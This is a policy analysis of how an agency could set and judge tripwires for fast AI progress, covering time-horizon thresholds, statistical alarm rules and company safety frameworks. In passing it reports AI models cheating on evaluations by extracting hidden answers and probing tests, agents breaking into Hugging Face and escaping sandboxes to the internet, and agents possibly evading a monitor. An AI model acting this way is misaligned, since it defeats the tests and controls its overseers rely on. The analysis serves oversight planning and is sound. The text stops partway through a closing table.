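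A company that waits for a threefold speed-up has little time left, so Forethought adds an early warning at a twofold speed-up. The warning goes off when a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. The long period reduces the risk that a run of luck sets it off. If AI is very likely the reason, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough to trigger the warning. Companies would have to measure their software progress every two months.

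This warning fails if the speed-up jumps from almost nothing to threefold. Forethought therefore wants companies to test each new model on, for example, ten research tasks. The test should be easy enough that a model capable of a threefold speed-up would almost certainly pass. A failure is then evidence that the model can't produce that speed-up, even if the test doesn't measure the speed-up itself.

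Anthropic may already have passed Forethought's warning level, a doubling of the pace of software progress. Under the *AI 2027* formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI at Anthropic implies software progress 2.4 times as fast, which is between the warning level and Forethought's threshold. But METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already much faster than in 2020–23. The agency has to record the baseline with the multiplier, or people will mean different things by "twice as fast".

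Anthropic also tests, separately from the automation index, whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of capability improvement. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly passed the threshold already.

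On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this conclusion on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Expectations give earlier warning, but outsiders can't check them against test results. The agency should log the filing and the judgement about the released model as separate entries.

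### Laboratories as their own judges

Almost all of these figures come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The companies have conflicting incentives. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that AI does much of its research. But a company that admits AI has doubled the pace of progress may have to adopt costly safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell which incentive is stronger.

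Outside review helps identify weaknesses in AI companies' risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. For the November assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks working with internal data. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains.

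Anthropic still decided what METR could publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it applies much less to a government reviewer bound by confidentiality.

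The estimate also depends on the choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The agency's worst case assumes a doubling throughout the industry, so the 1.4 is more relevant to it than the 1.9.

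Governments could ask for data that is harder to misrepresent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. An auditor could check the spending, but the capital share would be a rough indicator because it also rises when chips become more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. This last measure would be more informative than the share of tasks AI performs, since one good idea can matter more than many routine tasks.

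Better data may not be enough, because extreme scenarios of runaway progress may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, according to CSET. So the agency shouldn't treat indicators that show no warning signs as proof that it has time.

### Dangerous capabilities

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for choosing which dangerous capabilities should serve as tripwires. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and the risk must be difficult to reduce, because a company can adopt an easy safeguard immediately. It must carry a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion or a non-trivial chance of one costing over $100 billion. Its description must be clear enough to guide the design of tests, and it must be able to emerge fairly soon.

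He lists six candidates. Two are the ability to help non-experts and the ability to help moderately resourced state programmes with chemical and biological weapons. Two more are strengthening a state's cyberattacks and greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating AI research. AI-enabled fraud could fail the damage criterion, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

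Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test that anyone could practically run. For biological weapons, the limit eval might have an AI system guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. This would be slow and expensive, so companies would normally use cheaper tests that any system able to pass the limit eval should also pass. Failing a cheaper test is therefore good evidence that the system is still safe. Passing one proves little, but for the agency it is a leading indicator and a reason to pay for the limit eval.

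AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute hold most of the test results, but some evidence of cyber capability is public. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find flaws by itself, so this count lagged the announcement by about two months. It also leaves out flaws that attackers find, because they don't report them.

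### Economic effects and incidents

Economic data shows whether organisations are using AI, which matters to an employment ministry. Most of this data lags behind AI progress, because companies take time to buy a system and reorganise around it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up. AI companies have more detailed records. Anthropic (2026) studies how people use Claude at work by analysing consumer conversations and business requests, but this data covers only its own customers.

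Outsiders can observe some uses of AI directly. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A sharp rise would show that adoption is spreading, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of the code.

Incidents test a different assumption, that companies can control the systems they run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. METR then investigated the agents' behaviour, and lists the investigation among its independent reviews in *Featured Research*. An incident in a test shows what AI could already do, but it also gives early warning of similar incidents in ordinary use.

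Counts of smaller incidents are harder to interpret. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any time in August. According to Raj, its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, which comes to more than 20,000 that month. If the rate fell, the agents might be behaving better or might have become better at avoiding the monitor. The agency should rely mainly on serious incidents that someone outside the company has investigated.

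### A small set to start with

Seven indicators are probably enough for the agency to prepare for AI that can complete real, month-long projects. It should check them every month and update those that companies publish less often as soon as new figures appear. The list leaves out employment and adoption because they would change too late to affect what the agency does before August 2027, though an employment ministry would need them. The labels in the last column are relative to when AI can complete these projects.

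| Indicator | What faster movement than in the scenario would show | Who holds the data | Latest reading | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the leading clusters | Companies can run more experiments than the scenario assumes | Companies, with estimates by outsiders | Doubling about every 10 months | Leading |
| Time horizon at 50% and 80% success | Month-long test tasks will come early | METR | 12 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Leading |
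| Growth in capability, including unreleased models | Development itself is speeding up | Companies, and METR when they invite it | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic (October 2026) | Leading |
| Share of AI research at AL4 and at AL5 | People are directing less of the work | Companies | 26% at AL4 and none at AL5 at Anthropic (August 2026) | Leading |
| Success on real research tasks of 4–8 hours | Gains on tests carry over to messier work | OpenAI | 35% (October 2026) | Leading |
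| Serious software flaws disclosed each month | AI is finding flaws on a large scale | Public databases | About 1,500 at 21 organisations (June 2026) | Lagging |
| Serious incidents with an outside investigation | Companies have less control than the scenario assumes | Companies and outside investigators | Hugging Face break-in (July 2026) | Lagging |

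## Setting a tripwire and deciding that it has been crossed

Once the agency has chosen its indicators, it needs a threshold for each tripwire and a rule for deciding whether AI has reached it. The threshold depends mainly on how long the response takes to prepare. The rule has to work with measurements that are taken a few times a year and may be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### How lead time fixes the threshold

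The agency starts from the *critical level*, the capability at which its response must be ready. It then works out what level AI will have reached one lead time earlier:

tripwire = critical level / 2^(lead time / D)

where D is the doubling time. Suppose the response must be ready when AI systems complete 167-hour tasks, a month of work, and takes 12 months to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year, so the tripwire is 167/8, or about 21 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the long-run figure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tripwire is 51 hours. The table adds other lead times, and a doubling time of 1.5 months from the agency's fast scenario:

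| Lead time | D = 1.5 months | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42 hours | 99 hours | 124 hours |
| 12 months | 39 minutes | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 9 seconds | 2.6 hours | 16 hours |

The lead time affects the tripwire much more than the critical level does. With a four-month doubling time, doubling the critical level doubles the tripwire, but extending the lead time from 12 months to 24 divides it by eight. The agency's two-year programme is too slow for a tripwire at that pace, because the tripwire would be 2.6 hours, which the leading models passed in 2025. The emergency team takes only three months to assemble, so the agency can wait for a tripwire before assembling it, even in the fast scenario.

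The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but Fithian's results suggest that AI systems pass quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes. If a response takes three years and the doubling time is four months, the tripwire would be at 20 minutes, within that range, so the agency would get less warning than the formula implies.

The tripwire and the critical level also have to be measured at the same success rate and on the same kind of task. If the agency needs to be ready for 80% success on month-long tasks, the corresponding 50% horizon is about five times longer, so the 21-hour tripwire rises to roughly 100 hours.

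Errors in the measured time horizon shift the date when the tripwire is crossed. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise AI time horizons by 28–47%. METR estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. With a four-month doubling time, a 30% cut would delay the crossing by about two months. The agency could avoid most of this problem by setting a tripwire on the doubling time, which hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. But it would then need results from several new models to tell that growth had sped up.

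### Unreleased models and other delays

The lead time starts when AI reaches the tripwire, but the agency finds out later. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and the result can be published much later. For example, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but did not add it to its tracker until 8 May.

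Companies may also use a model internally for months before they release it, if they release it at all. According to The Indian Express, METR's November report on Anthropic covered three unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July. Anyone relying on public models would have been about four months behind, or a full doubling at the recent pace.

The agency should add these delays to its lead time. Suppose a model spends three months inside the company, METR takes one month to evaluate it, and the agency takes another month to review the result and decide. A 12-month response then has a lead time of 17 months. The tripwire falls from 21 hours to 9 with a four-month doubling time, and from 51 hours to 31 with a seven-month one. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, had passed the 9-hour tripwire by February 2026. An agency that trusts the four-month doubling time should start its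 12-month response now.

Access to unreleased models would shorten the delay. If the agency learned of each model as soon as its training finished, the delay would fall from five months to two, and the tripwire would rise from 9 hours to about 15.

### Thresholds above the range of the tests

For much of 2026, METR's tests couldn't reliably measure horizons as long as either of the original tripwires, 21 and 51 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A test can't show the limit of a model's ability unless the model fails some of the tasks.

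The longer tasks that METR added in November may now allow the agency to measure a crossing at 21 hours. Kinniment and colleagues' title nevertheless describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Changing the tasks can shift every horizon, so the agency also has to recalculate the doubling time and the tripwire on the new scale before comparing them with any new reading.

Longer tasks take more time to prepare. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they need a total of 3,200 hours. For 167-hour tasks they would need 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work for one person, and some attempts would fail. Test designers will probably have to rely on estimated task lengths for much of this range.

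### One reading, a confidence limit or several indicators

The simplest rule is to declare the tripwire crossed when METR's best estimate for any model is above it. This rule is quick to apply, but it gives small differences too much weight. METR's January note says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and 20% is only about one month of progress at the recent pace.

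A stricter rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the tripwire. A more cautious one declares a crossing unless the upper end is below it. Suppose the tripwire is 21 hours and measurements typically miss the true horizon by half a doubling, so the 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. These are the chances of an alarm:

| Rule | True horizon 15 hours | True horizon 21 hours | True horizon 42 hours |
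|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate above the tripwire | 17% | 50% | 98% |
| Best estimate above it for two models in a row | 3% | 25% | 96% |
| Lower limit above it | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| Upper limit above it | 85% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Every alarm in the first column is false. The lower-limit rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses half of the models that are already one doubling past the tripwire. With a four-month doubling time, a third of the 12-month lead time has gone by then. The agency could lower the tripwire, but if the interval always has the same width, halving the tripwire makes this rule the same as the first.

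The lower-limit rule has a worse fault when intervals vary in width, as real ones do. The less METR knows about a model, the wider its interval is, and the higher the best estimate must be to raise an alarm. So the agency is least likely to get a warning when its information is worst. The lower-limit rule makes sense if a false alarm would do great harm, for example by leading the government to restrict a whole industry. The first rule is better for deciding whether to assemble a small team.

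People drew different conclusions from METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by early March METR's estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, had convinced her that her prediction was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12 hours literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded from the same interval that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

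Both responses were reasonable. Cotra could easily revise a forecast and change it back later, so one noisy reading was enough for her. With a 21-hour tripwire, the Opus 4.6 result would have set off an alarm only under the upper-limit rule.

The agency can also combine indicators. Suppose it has three, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real crossing:

| Alarms required | False alarm | Real crossing detected |
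|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 99% |
| Any two | 3% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring two alarms is better on both counts than relying on a single indicator. But the calculation assumes that the indicators make independent errors. If two of them always rise and fall together, the two-alarm rule is no better than one indicator. Time horizons for software and for cyber attacks probably do move almost together, because both are measured by testing the same models on similar, easily checked tasks.

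Success on real research tasks is a more independent indicator. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on that work is probably no more than a few hours, far below 21 hours. Each indicator therefore needs its own threshold. Otherwise, the rule won't be met until performance on real work catches up with performance on tests. The agency should also check the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models, so the average would rise if researchers just gave them more monitoring to do.

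### The cumulative-sum test

A crossing at 21 hours tells the agency how close AI is to the critical level. A separate test can show whether AI is consistently ahead of the scenario, even if no single reading is remarkable. Factories use *cumulative-sum tests* to notice when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment. After each reading, the agency updates a running total:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

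Here x is the *standardised excess*, the gap between the reading and the scenario's path, divided by the typical measurement error. The allowance k, set at 0.5, stops small excesses from accumulating. S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a slow year doesn't cancel out a later acceleration. The agency raises the alarm when S reaches 4.

If the typical error is half a doubling, a reading at twice the scenario's level has an x of 2. Four readings might look like this:

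| Reading | Multiple of the scenario's level | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Third | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at the fourth reading, although that reading is slightly less extreme than the third.

If errors are independent and normally distributed, this test gives a false alarm about once in 340 readings. When AI moves one standard error above the path and stays there, the test detects the shift after about eight readings. A rule based on single readings, with the same false alarm rate, would need about 25.

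The usual settings suit a factory that measures its products every hour. If a new leading model appears every two months, the agency would wait 16 months for eight readings, which is longer than its lead time. Lowering the alarm level from 4 to 2 cuts the average wait to between four and five readings, or about nine months, and gives a false alarm about once in 39 readings. With six readings a year, that is one false alarm every six or seven years, which is reasonable if the alarm only leads to a review.

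The readings may also be too irregular for the test. METR added no models to its tracker between 8 May and early September 2026. It does not promise to cover every important model, and GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 were missing. The total will rise too quickly if METR mostly chooses models that seem impressive, and too slowly if it skips them.

A bigger problem is that the readings may not be independent. METR gives every model the same tasks, so if those tasks suit recent models, each reading will be too high for the same reason. Eight readings that are each one standard error too high would bring the total to exactly 4, even if AI is still on the scenario's path. The agency should keep a second total for an indicator that uses different tasks, and check both before declaring that the pace has changed.

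### The UK's cyber trend

In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to judge whether the pace of progress in AI cyber capabilities had changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how it estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, where each task requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a system. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

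If an agency needs 12 months to prepare for AI that completes 40-hour cyber tasks, that revision alone would have lowered its tripwire from 14-hour tasks in November to 7-hour tasks in February. An agency should fix the formula and the source of D in advance, and recalculate the threshold whenever the source publishes a new estimate. Otherwise, officials who see an awkward result could change whether AI has crossed the tripwire by choosing a new doubling time.

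Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Anyone using a rule based on single results would have concluded that progress had sped up. AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

AISI had good statistical reasons to wait. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. The models were clearly better than expected, but AISI couldn't measure how much better. In a cumulative-sum test, two readings would have to average 2.5 standard errors above the path to reach an alarm level of 4.

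AISI had also checked whether its earlier estimate of 4.7 months depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The agency could adopt this easy test as a rule and, if removing a single model changes the verdict, wait for another reading before saying that the trend has changed.

However, AISI's measurements were also known to understate what AI can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so that it can compare models over time. Without this limit, the success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. In its larger simulations of attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and the models would probably still improve with more. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.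 A tripwire on the 2.5-million-token horizon would therefore go off later than one that reflected what a well-funded attacker could do.

AISI did not decide which pace the trend was following, but it told organisations to invest in basic security now. They could act on this advice without knowing the pace, because stronger security would be worthwhile at either one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

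METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results in two other ways. The last two columns apply the agency's 21-hour tripwire:

| Cheating attempts | Best estimate | 95% interval | Best estimate above 21 hours? | Lower limit above 21 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
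| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Unknown |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, which equals about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a scale you would stop trusting because it shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put boots on.

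An agency could consistently use METR's normal method and record that Sol had not crossed the tripwire. This would stop officials from picking the answer they prefer, but METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

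METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That evidence is sensible for judging whether one model is dangerous, but using it for a tripwire on the pace of AI progress would be partly circular, because the agency wants to know whether the long-term trend still holds.

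OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. The agency shouldn't rely on a source that the developer can withdraw.

### How evaluations miss a crossing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how often tests fail to detect that AI has passed a threshold. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale and assumes that evaluators have tests for different points along it. An evaluation's result is the most dangerous capability that any test detects. Because some tests miss the capability they are designed to detect, the result is usually below the true level.

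The *sensitivity* k is the rate at which the tests detect capabilities at each point on the scale. If k is the same everywhere, the reported level is on average about 1/k below the true one, a gap that they call the *bias*. Once AI has moved a distance d past the threshold, the chance that the tests have still not detected the crossing is

e^(−k·d)

With a sensitivity of 0.5, that chance is 61% when AI is one unit past the threshold and 8% when it is five units past. With a sensitivity of 2, the chance is 14% when AI is one unit past.

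Bova and colleagues work through several cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with AI advancing one unit in each period. In most of them the threshold is at 5. The *lag* is the average delay before the tests detect a crossing, counting only the crossings that they do detect:

| Where the tests are sensitive | Chance of missing the crossing | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, high sensitivity | Almost zero | 0.5 periods |
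| Everywhere, a quarter of that sensitivity | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| High sensitivity up to 6, very low above it | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Lower sensitivity up to 6, very low above it | 40% | 1.27 periods |
| Either sensitivity, with the threshold above the point where testing drops off | Over 80% | About 1 period |

If one period is a four-month doubling, the lags in the first two rows are two and six months. The agency should add these lags to its lead time. The last row resembles a 21-hour tripwire on a test that is reliable only up to 16 hours.

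Evaluators who test only beyond the threshold would eventually notice the crossing, but they wouldn't see AI approaching it and might have no response prepared. If they test only near the current level, their estimates fall further behind as AI improves. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between the two kinds of test. They also warn that competition may lead companies to spend less on new tests as models become more capable, so old results can create unjustified confidence in newer models.

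The model is a way to reason about testing and has not been fitted to real evaluations. It puts all dangers on one scale, and the paper acknowledges that real sensitivities are hard to estimate. It also assumes that tests never give false positives, but an AI system can cheat and pass a test without having the ability it is meant to detect. Real evaluations can therefore be wrong in either direction, but weak tests that find no dangerous ability are still poor evidence that AI is below the threshold.

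### A third verdict: "cannot be measured"

With only two verdicts available, an agency that gets no usable reading will probably record "not crossed" and carry on. That treats a failed measurement as good news. The agency should have a third verdict, "cannot be measured", and decide in advance when it applies:

| Condition | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| The tripwire is above the range in which the test is reliable | A 21-hour tripwire on METR's tasks after May |
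| Defensible ways of scoring give opposite verdicts | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A leading model succeeds on almost all of the longest tasks | Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber tasks |
| A leading model has no published result two months after its release | GPT-5.5 on METR's tracker |

The verdict needs its own response, or people will use it to avoid dealing with unwelcome results. The agency could give itself a week to ask the developer and AISI for other evidence from a list agreed in advance, such as results on privately held tests or success rates on real work. Meanwhile, it would start the cheap parts of its response that take longest to arrange. If it still had no reliable measurement by a set deadline, perhaps three months away, it would treat the tripwire as crossed.

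Waiting three months uses up lead time, so the agency has to allow for it when it sets the threshold. With a four-month doubling time, lowering the tripwire from 21 hours to about 12 makes up for the three months. The lower threshold also makes a usable reading more likely, because it is within the range of METR's older tasks.

The main objection is that this could produce a permanent alarm. AI has repeatedly reached the limit of its tests, and if every outdated test counts as a crossing after three months, ministers will soon ignore the verdict. To limit this risk, the automatic step at the deadline should be reversible and do little harm if taken by mistake. An expensive or irreversible step should require positive evidence that AI has crossed the tripwire. The agency can also reduce the number of crossings declared because of outdated tests by paying for harder tests before AI reaches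 the limit of the old ones.

The deadline also gives developers a reason to help evaluators. If a model that is still unmeasured after three months counts as having crossed the tripwire, a developer who believes it hasn't will want to provide access, private test results and time for a proper evaluation. If unmeasured models counted as safe, the developer would have little reason to help when its model cheats or the evaluators run out of hard tasks.

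## What follows when a tripwire is crossed

The agency should decide in advance what it will do when AI crosses a tripwire. It should take the most disruptive steps last, because the crossing may be a false alarm.

### Four steps, from checking to restricting

Each step needs someone who can carry it out immediately, and that takes work beforehand:

| Step | Who decides | What must already be in place |
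|---|---|---|
| Re-examine the measurement | The chief analyst, within two weeks | Contracts with evaluators and access to developers' private test results |
| Replace the planning scenario | The director, advised by the expert panel | A draft of a faster scenario |
| Bring preparations forward | The director, up to an agreed sum | A reserve fund and signed agreements to borrow staff |
| Restrict the activity | Ministers or a regulator | A law that allows it, and inspectors who can check compliance |

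The analyst first looks for scoring mistakes, cheating by the model and results that depend on a few tasks, which is hard to do from outside the company. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends that governments learn to evaluate the leading AI systems themselves instead of relying on what developers report. The recommendation comes from 26 crisis games, in which typically 10 to 16 former officials, business leaders and other experts worked through a two-hour scenario. The games show what such people think they would need, but not whether it would work.

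The second step follows from the divergence record. Suppose the agency's scenario starts in January 2027 and has AI reach 80% success on month-long test tasks after three months, but AI gets there in two, so the pace ratio is 150%. If that pace continues, month-long real projects will arrive after 4.7 months, around 20 May, instead of in early August. The agency's new upper scenario has to be at least that fast, because AI has already progressed at that speed.

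The agency should start assembling the emergency team while the analyst is still reviewing the crossing, because assembling the team costs little and takes three months. Even if the agency starts on the day of the crossing, the team will be ready about ten days late, and waiting two weeks for the review would make it more than three weeks late.

Waiting for funds can cause longer delays. Suppose the tripwire for a 12-month response is 21 hours and the finance ministry takes three months to release the money. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon will be about 35 hours when work begins, and the response will be three months late. RAND suggests that legislators authorise emergency fiscal tools in advance, to take effect when job losses pass a set level. Unemployment insurance already works similarly, because spending on it rises in a recession without a new vote.

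The agency can't take the fourth step alone. It would need legal power to limit who may use a model or to stop a training run, and no UK law gives it that power over AI developers. A tripwire for restricting AI is useless if nobody can impose the restriction in time. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and governance to stop later, when it matters most. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way. He calls this a subjective opinion, and his argument for slowing down doesn't depend on it.

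### If-then commitments in company safety frameworks

AI companies have written their own version of the fourth step. In Karnofsky's full version of an if-then commitment, the company also promises to delay releasing or developing a model if the safeguards aren't ready. Without that promise, the company could release the model or keep developing it, and finish the safeguards later.

The commitments make most sense for safeguards that take a long time to prepare. Karnofsky's examples are making a model refuse dangerous requests reliably, protecting it from thieves who may have help from insiders, and having a sound plan against AI systems that seek power. He thinks that if a model passes the hardest practical test of a dangerous capability, the company should assume the model may well have that capability and act accordingly, since there is no better test to run.

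By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would. The company that makes such a commitment usually also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. Karnofsky noted that the early thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. Google's, for example, referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop a biological threat, and reasonable people could disagree about what counts as significant.

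### OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for each kind of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution.

In August, OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, after concluding that it might have reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers.

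On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, and also rated it Critical. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI at first gave access only to selected customers, and planned to extend it within weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work.

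In this case a preset threshold changed what OpenAI did. The company acted when it suspected that Astra had reached Critical, without waiting for proof, which is how such a commitment should work when measurements are uncertain. But reaching Critical, the highest level, did not keep either model off the market. The commitment does not promise to bar all use of a model at that level.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July because the company had underestimated what the model could do. When the threshold for a safeguard depends on how dangerous the company believes a model is, the safeguard won't start if the company underestimates the model.

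OpenAI responded by monitoring earlier, and now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system checks each token the model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, evidently because thresholds set for the models of 2023 needed more than occasional adjustment by 2026.

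### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Such a condition exists because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. However, the condition may almost never be met. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause.

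Anthropic changed the response before a model had crossed the threshold, and a company can do that to any voluntary commitment. A national plan that relied on the 2023 pledge would have lost that part immediately. The agency should therefore log changes to company frameworks in its divergence record and check which of its preparations assume that a company will stop.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

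Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than a crossed tripwire. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post on its alignment and security work, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

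In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

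Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, which Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. WPXI reports that he said no particular incident had caused this delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, but he did not give that as the reason either. In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, partly because of how fast AI had advanced since the summer.

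| When | Action | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | A preset threshold |
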